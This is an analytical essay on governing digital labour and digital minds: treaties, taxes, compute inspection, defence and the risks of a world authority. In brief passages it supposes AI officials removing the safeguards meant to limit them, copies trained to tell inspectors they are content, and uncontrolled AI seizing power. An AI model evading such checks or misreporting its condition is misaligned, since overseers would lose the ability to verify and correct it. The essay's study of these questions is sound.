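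The tax agreement also shows that a powerful member can get its companies exempted from some of the rules. Bloomberg Government's *Countries Carve Out US Business From Global Minimum Tax* reports that the Trump administration demanded an exemption for American companies. A draft of Congress's 2025 tax bill gave the United States leverage by including what Accounting Today's *OECD finalizes agreement on global minimum tax* describes as a "revenge tax". On 5 January 2026 the 147 members agreed that, for financial years starting in 2026 or later, the home-country rule and the backup rule would no longer apply to groups headquartered in the United States, as Wolters Kluwer's *The Side-by-Side Package and the fate of the Global Minimum Tax* explains. In return, the members reaffirmed that a country's own minimum tax on profits earned there takes priority. That tax still applies to American groups,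 according to Weil's *OECD Inclusive Framework Reaches Agreement on Pillar Two Side-by-Side Package*.

Any country with an adequate minimum tax can apply for the same treatment, but the accounting firm RSM notes that only the United States qualified at first. American officials argued that their companies already pay a 15% federal minimum on large profits at home and between 12.6% and 14% on profits abroad. The agreement survived and American companies still pay tax, but if a haven now undertaxes one of them, no other country can collect the difference under the two rules, so the haven has less reason to raise its rate.

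The United States got these terms without having to outgrow any other country, because it was already large enough that the others worried about its retaliation. If the leading AI power disliked a treaty on digital labour, it could try to win an exemption the same way. If it succeeded, the treaty would bind every state except the one with the most digital workers.

### Taxing machines that can move

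An income guarantee for people who lose their wages would need a large and reliable source of revenue. Once most of the world's income comes from machines, the obvious source is a tax on them. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel (2025) argue that a highly progressive tax on capital would then be essentially the only way to stop inequality from becoming extreme. They add that the tax would need strong international coordination, because capital moves to where taxes are low.

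They expect automation to make capital more mobile. Investors rarely ship old machines abroad, but they can build new ones there. Suppose an investor has equal capital in two countries. If one raises its tax and she puts all her profits into the other, she will have twice as much capital in the low-tax country as in the high-tax one after about a decade with a 5% return, but within a year with a 100% return. Factories that don't need skilled workers can also go almost anywhere, perhaps even to international waters or space, where no country has jurisdiction.

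A tax haven today has a small economy because its output depends on its population and on technology that other rich countries share. Other states can therefore sanction it at little cost to themselves. In a fully automated world, the country that attracts the most capital might soon outgrow all the others combined and be able to threaten any that wanted to sanction it. This is the case in the bottom row of the table above, where no discount factor is high enough. Trammell and Patel offer only the "tenuous hope" that AI will be very good at monitoring agreements and making threats of punishment credible.

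A state can tax land and minerals without a treaty, because they can't move abroad. But natural resources bring in only about 5% of the world's income, and no one would want to own them if the tax took more than their whole yield. Their share of income might rise a great deal once solar panels and robot factories cover the planet, so the tax would be a better source of revenue at the end of a boom than at the start.

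Korinek and Lockwood (2026) treat the taxation of autonomous AI systems as a harvesting problem. As in a fishery, a government that takes less now leaves more to grow, and the best tax rate depends on how heavily people discount the future. But when there are several governments, a state that holds back so that its AI capital can grow may lose it to a state with lower taxes, just as a careful fisher may leave fish for a neighbour to catch.

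Even a successful global tax on capital would mainly help humans. Like Hanson's tax on emulations, it would do nothing for digital workers unless governments spent some of the revenue on them.

### Bans without a treaty to enforce them

Governments sometimes adopt the same rule even though those that don't face no penalty. Assadi notes that very different countries have similar laws on human cloning, and treats this as part of a wider convergence since the end of the Cold War, which has come about through official bodies, activist networks and shared policy debates. Hanson has suggested that national elites might gradually merge into a global one that acts as a kind of world government.

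After the birth of Dolly the sheep in 1996, dozens of countries banned cloning human beings. The United Nations failed to agree on a treaty, and in 2005 its General Assembly instead adopted a non-binding declaration against human cloning by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. The United States has no federal law against reproductive cloning. Even so, as far as anyone knows, nobody has cloned a person.

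The bans on human cloning show that governments can converge on a rule when breaking it brings little reward, which is the easy case in the repeated game. Hardly anyone has much to gain from cloning a person. The procedure would be dangerous, and the clone would be a baby who needed about twenty years to grow up and would have no particular reason to work for less than anyone else. A digital mind is also a copy, but a copy of a digital lawyer can start earning immediately, so the bans are less encouraging for digital labour than they first appear.

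Agreement could become easier if people came to want the same things. Assadi considers several ways this might happen. Better social science might settle disagreements that are really about facts, or careful reflection might lead people towards the same moral views. Growing wealth might also reduce conflict, because people who already have plenty gain less from taking more. If so, a rich state might accept a costly limit on copying for the sake of peace. But Assadi notes that this depends on a feature of present human psychology that may change. It would probably change among digital minds if competition favoured those that always wanted more machines. The argument is also weaker for a government that wants wealth mainly as a means to power.

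### What inspectors could count

Computing hardware would be much easier to track than the minds running on it. Very few companies can make advanced chips, as the American export controls have shown, so a treaty could have inspectors register every chip at the factory and later randomly check that chips were where their owners claimed. Satellites can spot large data centres by their buildings, cooling equipment and power lines, and electricity companies know how much power they supply. A data centre that draws a gigawatt could run about 5 million digital lawyers at 200 watts each, the figure in the earlier example.

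A state that wanted to break a cap on computing would have to buy chips, build data centres and connect them to power, which takes months or years. Inspectors might notice before the first illegal copy started work. In the game, L would then be close to zero, and even a fairly impatient government would have reason to comply. But secret chip plants and many small, scattered data centres would be harder to find, and the leading chipmaking states would have to let inspectors into factories full of trade secrets.

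A fixed cap would also weaken as software improved. If the computing needed for each digital worker halved every year, the same chips could run 32 times as many workers after five years. Members would have to keep lowering the cap, as the Montreal members repeatedly tightened their limits. Montreal's rules made that fairly easy, because once a meeting agreed to adjust the schedule for a chemical already covered, the change bound every member six months later. States might be less willing to give a majority that power over their whole economies.

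The number of minds is much harder to establish. The same machines could use a similar amount of electricity to run one very fast mind, run a thousand slow ones, train a new AI system or forecast the weather. Inspectors could read the operator's records, but they would have to trust the operator to keep them accurately. Korinek and Lockwood consider taxes on computing and on tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process and vendors often charge for. Counting tokens would not help much either, because a million tokens could come from one long-lived mind or from thousands of short-lived copies.

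It would be harder still to find out how the minds live. A copy that spends sixteen hours in a virtual garden on its own hardware may use as much power as one that works all day. A vendor could also pause the copy for those sixteen hours and use the machine for another worker. An outside observer could not use the electricity bill to tell which of these was happening. Interviews with the copies would have limited value, because the vendor could have trained them to say they were content.

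Cryptography might help with part of this. A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove a claim about data without revealing the data. Assadi mentions such proofs as a way for states to release only the information that a bargain requires. An operator might use one to show that, according to its records, no copy worked more than eight hours a day, without exposing its clients' secrets. The proof could not show that the records were complete or that the copies had enjoyed their rest.

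A treaty is therefore much better suited to limiting computing than to protecting the minds that use it. A vendor can abolish rest overnight by changing a setting, and the other members might not find out for years, if ever. As L grows, d^L falls towards zero, so a promise about treatment stops being worth keeping for any government that sees it only as a burden. An enforceable cap on computing might keep human wages up by keeping digital labour scarce. But like the permit system described earlier, it could leave every copy at subsistence and give the extra revenue to the owners of the machines.

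### AI diplomacy in late 2026

Governments and AI companies were discussing a slower pace of AI development in autumn 2026, though not because of digital labour. In his 12 September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to accepting outside evaluators without waiting for other companies. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, agreed on the need to pace development and promised to match that commitment, according to the news agency ANI. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

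On 29 September, President Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors. No court can enforce it. The Associated Press reported that Trump promised the same day never to "stifle" AI.

Four days earlier, after Trump met President Xi Jinping, the United States had announced a channel for reporting AI incidents to China and a regular dialogue between the two governments, with the next exchange due by November. Axios reported that the American side calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while China's statement calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Such a channel could reduce the problem of private information, since each government would learn sooner about the other's accidents, but it imposes no obligations or penalties on either government.

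These measures mainly address accidents, misuse and loss of control. None would limit the number of digital workers, their hours or their pay. An agreed slowdown would delay the spread of digital labour as a side effect, and give governments more time to negotiate before a permissive state could outgrow them. If the United States and China ever let each other's inspectors count chips for safety reasons, a later treaty on digital labour could use the same inspectors. The measures they announced in September include no inspections.

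## Living beside a permissive state

A restrictive state can keep its own limits even if it can neither persuade nor force its neighbour to adopt any. It accepts that the neighbour will grow faster, and tries to make itself so hard to conquer that an attack would not be worthwhile. Assadi counts this as a third way to escape competitive pressure.

This option depends on a defensive advantage, meaning that holding territory and property takes far fewer resources than seizing them. On Hear This Idea, Assadi added that a state must be able to protect its resources without great constraints on how it uses them. A state that could survive only by working its digital minds around the clock in weapons factories would have to give up the eight-hour rule.

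### The Andaman Islands

For a long time, the farmers who displaced foragers on the major continents could not cross the open sea. Assadi suggests that this is why foragers on the Andaman Islands, in the Indian Ocean, kept their way of life. The islanders didn't need a treaty with the farmers or an army to match theirs.

This protection ended when ships could reach the islands. Britain founded a permanent penal colony there in 1858, and the diseases that came with it helped reduce the Great Andamanese from several thousand people to a few dozen. Another group, the Sentinelese, still live by foraging on their own island and have fired arrows at a helicopter, but they could not stop the Indian navy. They are safe mainly because the Indian government forbids outsiders to approach. A restrictive state whose defences became obsolete would likewise depend on the restraint of a much stronger neighbour.

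### How long an advantage lasts

Suppose an attacker has to spend k times as much as the defender to succeed. If the restrictive state spends a share d of its output on defence and the neighbour spends a share a on attack, the state is safe as long as the neighbour's economy is no more than

k × d / a

times as large as its own. In the table, the restrictive state spends 10% and the neighbour 2%. They start at the same size, the neighbour doubles every year, and the eight-hour rule cuts the restrictive state's growth to a third of that speed.

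| Attacker's spending per dollar of defence (k) | Largest neighbour the state can hold off | Time until the neighbour is that large |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 5 times its size | 3.5 years |
| $10 | 50 times | 8.5 years |
| $100 | 500 times | 13.4 years |
| $1,000 | 5,000 times | 18.4 years |

Each tenfold increase in the advantage delays conquest by about five years, and the neighbour can cancel that delay by spending 20% of its output instead of 2%. If the gap keeps widening, a fixed advantage therefore only postpones conquest.

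On Earth, the gap in size might stop widening. If waste heat ended growth when the neighbour was about a hundred times as large as the state, a defensive advantage of about 20 to 1 would hold the neighbour off permanently (or 200 to 1 if the neighbour spent 20%). A state whose rules slowed growth by only 1% would need almost no advantage.

Rivals might also catch up. The research organisation RAND describes one view in which competitors erode an early lead in AGI by investing and imitating, and another in which the leader entrenches itself permanently. Davidson, in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, expects much imitation by default. AI companies would want to sell their services to foreign factories, where most of the world's workers and machines are, and new technology would spread with those services. In his simplest model of accelerating growth, larger trading blocs grow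 faster, so a country with 25% of world output can't outgrow the other 75% if the others trade among themselves. A large restrictive bloc might therefore keep up with a small permissive state if its rules were mild. Imitation would help less under a harsh rule, because a restrictive state that copied every invention would still get only a third of the working hours from each machine.

### Bombs and shields

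Small states can also protect themselves by threatening retaliation. Assadi thinks a coalition with nuclear weapons and 5% of world output might have significant leverage over one with 95%. He puts North Korea's economy at about a twentieth of South Korea's (South Korea's central bank puts it nearer a sixtieth), but North Korea's nuclear weapons and the artillery it has aimed at Seoul give it far more influence than its economy alone would.

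On Hear This Idea, Assadi imagines nations with different rules about digital minds, each owning an antimatter bomb that could blow up the world. A nation that refused to build hyper-competitive minds could then threaten to detonate its bomb if a nation full of them attacked. Assadi acknowledges that it is strange to call such a bomb defensive, a point he credits to the researcher Lukas Finnveden. The threat would also be hard to believe in response to anything less than an invasion, since few governments would destroy the world over a hacked data centre. Accidents are another danger. If each of 200 states had a 0.1% chance every year of setting off its bomb by mistake, the chance of at least one doing so would be about 18% a year.

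New technology might make retaliation impossible. *The Free World Must Prevail*, from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, predicts that superintelligence would compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, and that inventions such as impenetrable missile defence would repeatedly upset deterrence. Assadi suggests that if only one nuclear power could block missiles, it might be able to conquer the world, and that if every country could, the one with the best conventional weapons might. Although a missile shield is defensive, it would make small states less safe if they relied on retaliation.

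In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, criticises a scenario of AI-driven catastrophe for keeping everyone else's economic and defensive capabilities at roughly today's level, even though curing cancer and uploading minds are possible in it by 2029. By his reasoning, a restrictive state would also have superhuman engineers working on its defences, though for shorter hours than those in a permissive state.

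Both predictions are conjecture, and Assadi leaves open whether technology will ultimately favour defence. He also thinks people have little control over this, because it depends on what turns out to be possible to invent. The advantage may differ between kinds of conflict. In the LessWrong discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, one commenter expects a country further into an AI boom than its rivals to become much harder for them to hack. The permissive state would then be the more secure side in a cyber conflict.

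Strong defences would help a restrictive state hold its own territory, but they would also protect permissive states, making it harder for a coalition to impose limits on them by force.

### Two senses of "outcompeted"

Even a state that nobody can conquer may be outcompeted. Bostrom distinguishes two senses in which efficient competitors could outcompete flourishing minds. In the first, the competitors gradually take the flourishing minds' resources until those minds die out. In the second, flourishing minds survive indefinitely, perhaps in undiminished numbers, but their shares of the population and of the world's wealth keep shrinking.

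Suppose a restrictive state and its neighbour each have 100 units of resources. If the neighbour takes 99 of the state's units, the state is close to extinction in the first sense. If the neighbour instead finds 99,800 new units, the state still has its 100, but its share has fallen from 50% to 0.1%. A strong defence prevents only the first outcome.

Bostrom doubts that flourishing minds could hold off their competitors in the long run. Even if they could, he would call the second outcome a disaster because of the "tremendous loss of opportunity". The competitors would consume space, sunlight and matter that flourishing minds could have put to better use. In a footnote, he allows that strict property rights might limit the damage to resources that flourishing minds did not already own. These minds might also claim some new territory before their more efficient competitors took the rest.

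Bostrom's goal is to maximise the total resources of flourishing minds, and he accepts that their share could fall while their total rose. On his account, this outcome is bad because those minds end up with less than they could have had, not because their share shrinks. In the example, the difference is up to 99,800 units.

### When a small share is enough

People who already live in the restrictive state might not mind this loss. If each extra dollar matters less to the rich than to the poor, as in Assadi's argument that wealth reduces conflict, a small share of the world's resources may be worth almost as much to them as a large one. A citizen with a secure income of $1 million a year would gain very little from a thousand times as much if her enjoyment of money levelled off around there. She could live well in a state with 0.1% of the world's resources, just as people in Luxembourg live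 well with about 0.1% of the world's output.

How quickly enjoyment levels off as income rises makes a large difference. If every doubling of income added the same amount to a person's welfare, falling from $1 billion to $1 million would be as bad as falling from $100,000 to $100. Hardly anyone would think these losses equally serious, which suggests that enjoyment levels off faster at high incomes than this assumption implies.

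The argument from enjoyment applies to people who already exist. Someone who cares about how many good lives there will ever be can reply that another unit of resources could support another life, and that the thousandth such life is worth as much as the first. On that view, a secure enclave that leaves 99.9% of the available resources to others may have lost nearly all the potential value. Forethought's *Better Futures* draws a related distinction between surviving (avoiding near-term catastrophe) and flourishing (improving the future if we survive). It argues that work on flourishing deserves roughly the same priority as work on survival, because more is at stake and fewer people work on it, although progress is probably harder.

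The size of the loss also depends on what the permissive state does with its resources. If its digital minds enjoy their lives, as Hanson expects, much of the value that Bostrom fears losing would still exist across the border. Assadi guesses that a future decided by competition would probably be better than nothing, but that people should try to improve on it if they can do so without extreme risks. If the state's digital minds suffer, the outcome is worse than a lost opportunity, because every new machine adds to the suffering.

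### Who is protected

A defensive advantage would help most with the regulatory race. A state that no longer feared conquest would have no reason to drop its rules because its neighbour's army was growing or might grow. Cheap exports and mobile capital would still put pressure on the government, since clients and investors could take their business across the border. The state would also need to get by without its neighbour's goodwill, because a neighbour a hundred times its size would lose little by ending trade with it.

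Even without a threat of conquest, foreign competition could lower human wages, so the state would still need its own limits on digital labour and a trade barrier. Wages there might hold up, but incomes across the border could rise far higher, at least for people who owned machines. Some citizens would then want to leave or change the rules, and it is harder for a government to keep its laws when its own voters oppose them than to defend them against a foreign army.

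The restrictive state's eight-hour rule would secure rest only for digital minds inside its borders. If the neighbour's digital population grew to a hundred times the restrictive state's, the rule would cover about 1% of all digital minds. The state also could not be sure of protecting its own digital minds, because a spy who stole one copy of a well-treated digital lawyer could run a million more abroad.

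### Resources that nobody owns yet

Davidson points out in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* that less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth. A restrictive state that held only half the planet would have less than half a billionth of the Sun's energy, and a permissive state could take the rest without attacking anybody. Davidson is unsure whether the race for space would be winner-takes-all, in which case a country with 60% of world output might get more than 90% of the solar system. If it were not, grabbing space would let an already dominant country secure its position but would not make a country dominant.

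Assadi considers a rule under which whoever reaches a star first owns it permanently and nobody may use violence. Defence is then perfect, but the competition still favours those who care most about grabbing stars. He and his interviewer also discuss whether attackers or defenders would have the advantage in a space war. Defenders might see an attack from far away, but a small, fast projectile could arrive from any direction and badly damage a planet. The victim might not know whom to retaliate against. In tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe will put groups of galaxies permanently out of each other's reach, which would be a perfect defence for anyone who had already settled one.

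Assadi also recounts Shulman's suggestion that people with good aims could win such a race by grabbing resources as fast as anyone else, preserving their goals, and turning to what they valued once their rivals could no longer threaten them. They would lose almost no speed if preserving their goals took almost no resources. This works better for some aims than for others. Settlers can put off music and leisure, but a state that postponed the eight-hour rule until after the race would work its digital minds without rest in the meantime. It would also have to resist the selection for tireless workers that the rule was meant to prevent. Dividing up space in advance would avoid this, but would require an agreement.

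### A lower bound on the probability

Assadi combines his three routes into a lower bound on the probability of an evolutionary future, one that competition takes in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. If such a future is inevitable when all three routes fail, it must be at least as likely as their joint failure:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of these)

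If someone gives these the values 0.7, 0.6 and 0.7, the bound is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.7 ≈ 0.29. These numbers are invented, and Assadi does not argue for any particular estimate in the paper. On the podcast he called the multiplication "kind of goofy" but put his own lower bound at around one tenth. He wants to show how much confidence it takes to dismiss the possibility. To get the bound below 1%, someone would have to be 99% sure of one route, or about 78% sure of each, even if the earlier ones had failed.

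The conditions in the formula matter because a world without a world government may be one where conquest is hard. The last factor could therefore be lower than a general estimate of the chance that defence fails. Strong defences might also make treaty-breakers harder to punish, which would raise the second factor.

A 20% chance that humans die out or uncontrolled AI systems seize power first would lower the result in the example from 0.29 to about 0.24. Assadi also said the calculation should count only futures that nobody can later reverse, which would lower the result by an amount he did not estimate.

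The bound also assumes that nothing outside the three routes could prevent such a future. Assadi finds it difficult to see what else could, but this doesn't show that nothing can. Rested, contented minds might be more competitive, in which case competition could lead to a future people would have chosen anyway. Rules that hurt competitiveness might also survive because technology keeps changing too fast for selection to remove them, as Assadi thinks has happened in recent history. If there is a 25% chance that something like this works when all three routes fail, the bound in the example falls from 0.29 to 0.22.

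The true probability could also be well above the bound, because a route can exist and still fail. A world government might permit free copying, and a strong defensive advantage might protect only the communities that use it. If a few restrictive states lived securely on 0.1% of the world's resources while competition shaped the rest, their citizens would have chosen their own future, but humanity as a whole would not have.

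## The dangers of a single world authority

A world authority could choose for humanity as a whole, but if it chose badly, nobody outside it could correct the mistake. Bostrom lists several things that usually limit the damage when a single state goes wrong: rivals may overtake or invade it, some of its people emigrate, foreign inventions reach it, and its reformers can copy better-run societies. A bad world authority would face none of these pressures. He adds that it might last forever if it had good enough surveillance and ways of controlling minds.

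### Why totalitarian regimes ended

*The Totalitarian Threat*, Caplan's chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008), examines how the worst governments so far have ended. Totalitarian governments try to control almost every area of life. By the estimates he cites, the Soviet Union killed about 20 million civilians, Nazi Germany 25 million and Maoist China 65 million. None of the three stayed totalitarian for very long, and Caplan asks whether this was inherent in the system or just luck.

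Caplan thinks it was largely luck that the totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century did not last. Only military defeat removed the Nazis. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and were secure even while millions starved. Their systems softened because later leaders were unwilling to keep accepting such suffering, which Caplan attributes mainly to the existence of freer countries. Senior officials saw that people elsewhere were richer and happier, and lost faith. A regime can shield its future leaders from such doubts by closing its borders, as North Korea has. But then it stops learning from other countries, and may fall so far behind that they can overthrow it at little risk.

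A totalitarian world government would escape this dilemma. Its officials would have no better country to visit, and it could stagnate for centuries without falling behind anyone. Caplan thinks stagnation might even help, since rulers would find it easier to avoid all change than to avoid only the changes that threaten them.

The evidence is thin because there have been few such regimes, and Caplan counts the collapse of the whole Soviet bloc as basically one observation. North Korea also fits his argument poorly. The Kim family has held power since 1948 and handed it down twice, although the country has fallen far behind South Korea. If closed regimes can survive that long beside richer rivals, rivals are a weaker safeguard than Caplan supposes, and losing them would matter less.

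Caplan gives a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within a thousand years and then last for at least a thousand more. His estimate drops to 0.1% if the number of independent countries does not fall in that time, and rises to 25% if it falls to one. He admits that these figures are guesses, and he has no model behind them. Together they imply that he sees at most about a 20% chance of a world government forming, because 20% of 25% is already 5%.

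The contrast between 0.1% and 25% is less impressive than it looks. A totalitarian world government would itself reduce the number of countries to one, so nearly every case that Caplan fears falls under the 25% condition by definition. The 25% is more informative. Caplan expects any world government to begin democratically, so this figure is his estimate of the chance that a democratic world state becomes a tyranny and stays one for a thousand years.

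Bostrom suggested to Caplan in correspondence that a democratic world government might protect people from a totalitarian one better than the present system does. Bostrom had also argued that a country with a breakthrough in AI could subjugate the rest. Caplan replied that modern communications would let other countries catch up too quickly. Davidson's later work on uneven growth weakens this reply. If one permissive state could come to produce most of the world's output, forgoing a world government today would not ensure that the world stays divided.

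According to 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, such a regime would first have to dominate a large part of the world, and then eliminate outside competition, internal resistance, and political and social change. These obstacles are a good reason to think the danger is small today. But an authority strong enough to stop a race between states would already have dominance and no outside competition, so anyone who captured it would only have to eliminate internal resistance and political and social change.

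### What control over copying adds

Caplan quotes George Orwell's *1984* on the four ways a ruling group can lose power: outsiders conquer it, the masses revolt against its misrule, a strong and discontented middle group forms, or the rulers lose the will to govern. A world authority would have no outsiders to fear, and digital labour could remove much of the danger from the other three.

Rulers fear revolts partly because they need their subjects to work, pay taxes and serve in the army. A government whose economy and army ran on software could ignore a general strike. The discontented middle group would come largely from officials and officers, and Shulman's copies of one trusted mind could replace them all. As for the will to govern, Assadi points out that AI systems need not age or die, and that somebody might be able to reset them to an earlier state if their goals drifted. He presents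 this as a way for humanity to preserve its chosen values, but a tyrant could use it to preserve his own.

Caplan thought better surveillance alone would do little for totalitarian regimes, because they have always coped with dissidents and the real threat to them came from reformers at the top. He worried about brain scans that could expose secret sceptics in the ruling party, and about life-extension technology that could keep a dictator in power indefinitely. A ruler who could copy loyal officials and restore them from backups would not need either technology.

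The people in charge of copying would therefore hold the most dangerous office in the government. An elected assembly might command the police by law, but if a licensing bureau with fifty staff could start a million loyal officers overnight, the assembly would depend on the bureau's goodwill. The bureau could also lose control of the officers, because identical officers share the same weaknesses, and an intruder or an argument that turned one could turn the rest.

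Limits on copying would also give the authority power over who exists. Caplan considered a similar power over human reproduction. If genetic screening for personality became cheap and parents alone decided how to use it, he would lower his 5% estimate to 3%, because parents want different things for their children. If governments regulated it extensively, he would raise the estimate to 10%, because officials could select for docility. He advises leaving such choices to individuals. That advice fails for digital minds, because unrestricted copying starts the race to the bottom. The authority could change the population within a few years, without altering anyone, by licensing copies of obedient minds and refusing licences to critics.

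A world authority would also have to decide which minds count as persons, and its decision would apply everywhere. In 1800, most of the powerful governments permitted slavery somewhere in their territory, and a world government founded then would probably have permitted it too. Because countries abolished slavery at different times, people who escaped from the American South could find safety in Canada. A digital mind that its own state treated as property might likewise send a copy of itself to a country that treated it as a person, but under a single authority there would be no such country. The authority could also make the opposite mistake and give votes and incomes to billions of programs that felt nothing, in which case humans and conscious digital minds everywhere would lose political influence and income.

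The libertarian Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* raises a similar objection about humans, who could no longer "vote with their feet" against bad policies under a world government. Caplan adds that governments treat citizens well partly to keep them and their capital from leaving. This incentive protects digital workers much less, because a worker that runs on its employer's machine usually can't leave, while the employer's capital can. Competition between governments therefore tends to favour the employer.

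### Decay without rivals

Hanson worries instead that a world government would work less well over time. In *Will World Government Rot?*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, he contrasts systems that improve over time with systems that decay. Large software programs become so entangled that their owners eventually replace them. Legal codes grow more complex and harder to change, older firms grow more slowly, and empires rise and fall. Biospheres and industries with many different firms, however, keep accumulating innovations. Hanson asks which group global governance belongs to, but does not claim to know.

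Most of Hanson's examples of decay involve plenty of competition. Old firms slow down in crowded markets, and many empires fell with rivals at their borders. Competition did not stop their decay, but it allowed newer firms and states to replace them. A world authority would prevent that. Hanson's argument therefore requires only that all governments decay and that this one would have no rival ready to replace it, not that officials grow lazy without rivals.

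Decay might not end a tyranny, since Stalin and Mao were safest when their economies performed worst. If decay did bring down the world authority, its limits on digital labour would end too, and the race would resume among whatever states emerged. Assadi observes that even a million years of world government would be only a tiny fraction of the time the Earth can still support life.

A competent world government would still be dangerous. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, also on Overcoming Bias, Hanson doubts that a world government of any present type would last long. He then imagines one run by futarchy, his proposal that people choose measurable goals and betting markets pick the policies to reach them. If its goal were to preserve itself while pleasing its residents, it might suppress every rival while the culture drifted comfortably towards extinction. *Dangers of Competent Governance*,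 on the same blog, predicts that stronger governance would make some places much better adapted and others much worse. Hanson thinks this variation would help in the long run, presumably because the successful places would outlast the rest. Under a single government, the whole world would depend on how well that government adapted. A civil service of tireless copies could be competent in the same way and carry the same risk.

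Hanson thinks the world has already lost much of this variety without a world government. *The World Forager Elite*, from Overcoming Bias, lists nuclear power, aircraft, radio spectrum and human cloning as areas where countries have adopted similar rules, even though a country might gain by choosing different ones. In early 2020, health authorities in most countries switched to lockdowns and masks at almost the same time, and he saw no strong new evidence for the change. He attributes this conformity to a worldwide elite whose members talk until they agree. Regulators then follow, because they would be blamed far more for a failure if they had deviated. He compares this system, which nobody commands, to a band of foragers who settle disputes by gossip.

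Hanson overstates how fully countries agree. Sweden kept restaurants and most schools open in the spring of 2020, and in 2021 British researchers deliberately infected volunteers with the virus, a type of trial Hanson had said was rejected everywhere. Some of the agreement also has simpler causes. One commenter on the post argues that politicians tighten aviation rules because crashes put them under pressure to act, and Hanson allows that major powers may have controlled nuclear power because it is so closely related to nuclear weapons.

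Still, this conformity could make a world authority less necessary. Hanson notes that only a few countries can use a new technology at first, and regulators elsewhere may later hesitate to defy the standards those countries set. If the first countries with large digital workforces limited copying, others might follow without being forced. But regulators would be just as hesitant to limit copying if the first countries had allowed it freely.

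### Narrow mandates, vetoes and expiry dates

Some supporters of world institutions think critics notice only the harm that governments do. A speaker in IEET's *Strengthening Transnational Governance to Mitigate Risks* argues that even the worst excesses of Stalin's rule affected the average person less than the lack of a government does in Somalia. But people who reject a world authority would keep about 200 national governments, so Somalia is the wrong comparison. A better reply is to design an authority that cannot do much harm.

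The founders of a world authority could start by giving it very few tasks. Bostrom imagines a superintelligent machine that enforces a few background conditions so discreetly that residents hardly notice it. He warns against assuming that every singleton would share the faults of large human bureaucracies, such as rigidity and a tendency to expand their own powers. Somebody would still have to decide whether the machine's rules could change. Any mistake in the rules would be permanent unless someone could change them, and whoever had that power would rule the world.

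Caplan doubts that a narrow mandate would stay narrow. He argues that a world environmental agency with enough power to succeed would end up running much of its members' domestic policy, because environmental rules affect so much of the economy. An agency for digital labour would have even wider reach, since digital labour might be most of the economy. Limited powers have also expanded under federal constitutions. The American constitution lets Congress regulate commerce among the states, and in 1942 the Supreme Court ruled that this covered wheat a farmer grew for use on his own farm, because home-grown wheat affected the national market. By the same reasoning, a world authority could regulate a digital gardener that somebody ran at home for private use.

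A federal structure would make a world authority less dangerous. Local governments with their own courts and police could organise resistance, and Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might deliberately maintain a variety of societies within it. If the authority set only minimum protections for digital minds, its members could experiment with stronger ones, and humans, at least, could choose where to live.

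An expiry date binds a world authority only if someone else can make it leave. Forethought's model for an interim mandate is Intelsat, an international satellite organisation. Its founders set it up under temporary rules in 1964 and replaced them with permanent ones in 1973, and the United States accepted a smaller share of the vote. But Intelsat had no army to help it keep power. The Roman republic gave dictators emergency powers for up to six months, and the custom held for centuries, until Sulla and then Caesar, who both commanded armies, took the office without that limit. A world authority's members might design its digital officials to stop working unless several states renewed their licences each year, but officials capable of running the world might also be able to remove this safeguard.

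An expiry date would also weaken the limits. If states expected free copying to return in two years, they would start building data centres now, and the race would begin before the authority ended. If the old limits instead stayed in force until every member agreed on new ones, any state that liked the existing arrangement could preserve it for ever by refusing to agree.

Bostrom describes a safeguard for individual minds that might also work for governments. In a "safety pact", a mind that plans to modify itself lets a trusted agent, perhaps a copy of its present self, reverse any changes the mind would not have approved beforehand. The founders of an authority could similarly store copies of its first officials and let them overrule their successors. This would protect the constitution against gradual corruption, but it would also make the founders' mistakes harder to correct.

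Forethought wants several governments to share control, so that if one becomes authoritarian, the others can oppose it. Suppose five states share control. At any given time, each has a 20% chance of being willing to support an abuse of power and, separately, a 20% chance of refusing to enforce a limit it should enforce.

| States that must agree | Chance that an abuse gets through | Chance that members block proper enforcement |
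|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.7% | 26% |
| 5 of 5 (each has a veto) | 0.03% | 67% |

If each of the five states has a veto, a tyranny needs five bad governments at once, but at least one of them blocks legitimate enforcement two times out of three. The United Nations Security Council has this defect, and in February 2022 Russia vetoed a resolution against its own invasion of Ukraine. The five states could require unanimity to give the authority new powers and a simple majority to enforce existing limits, if they trusted a court to tell the two apart.

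The table also assumes that the five governments go wrong independently. If Hanson is right about global elites, they would tend to go wrong together. In the extreme case, where all five always took the same side, the chance of abuse would be 20% under any voting rule.

### Weak enough to be safe, strong enough to work

An authority strong enough to enforce just limits on its most powerful member could also enforce unjust orders. The right to secede shows how hard it is to allow one without the other. Caplan argues that if a few totalitarian states divided the world between them, secession would be their great danger, because one of the new countries might liberalise and make the rest look bad. A right to secede would protect people against a world tyranny for the same reason. But a country that could leave could also abandon the limits, so the authority would enforce them little better than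 an ordinary treaty.

A world authority might be safer if it had no army or police and could only withhold advanced chips from a state, with the consent of four of the five members. It could still badly damage a digital economy, but it could not arrest its critics or occupy their country. It would lose this power over any member that learned to make its own chips, so it would have to keep chipmaking in very few places and inspect them closely.

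Such an authority could enforce a cap on digital workers, which might hold up human wages and would free governments from the fear that a rival was copying without limit. But enforcing a cap, like counting chips under a treaty, would not reveal how the copies lived. To protect them, the authority would need inspectors who could look inside any computer. Caplan quotes Wright, who asks whether people would rather lose sovereignty over their freezers, which inspectors might search for anthrax, or over their lives. To check how a digital mind lived, an inspector would have to read its records and perhaps its thoughts, which is far more intrusive than searching a freezer.

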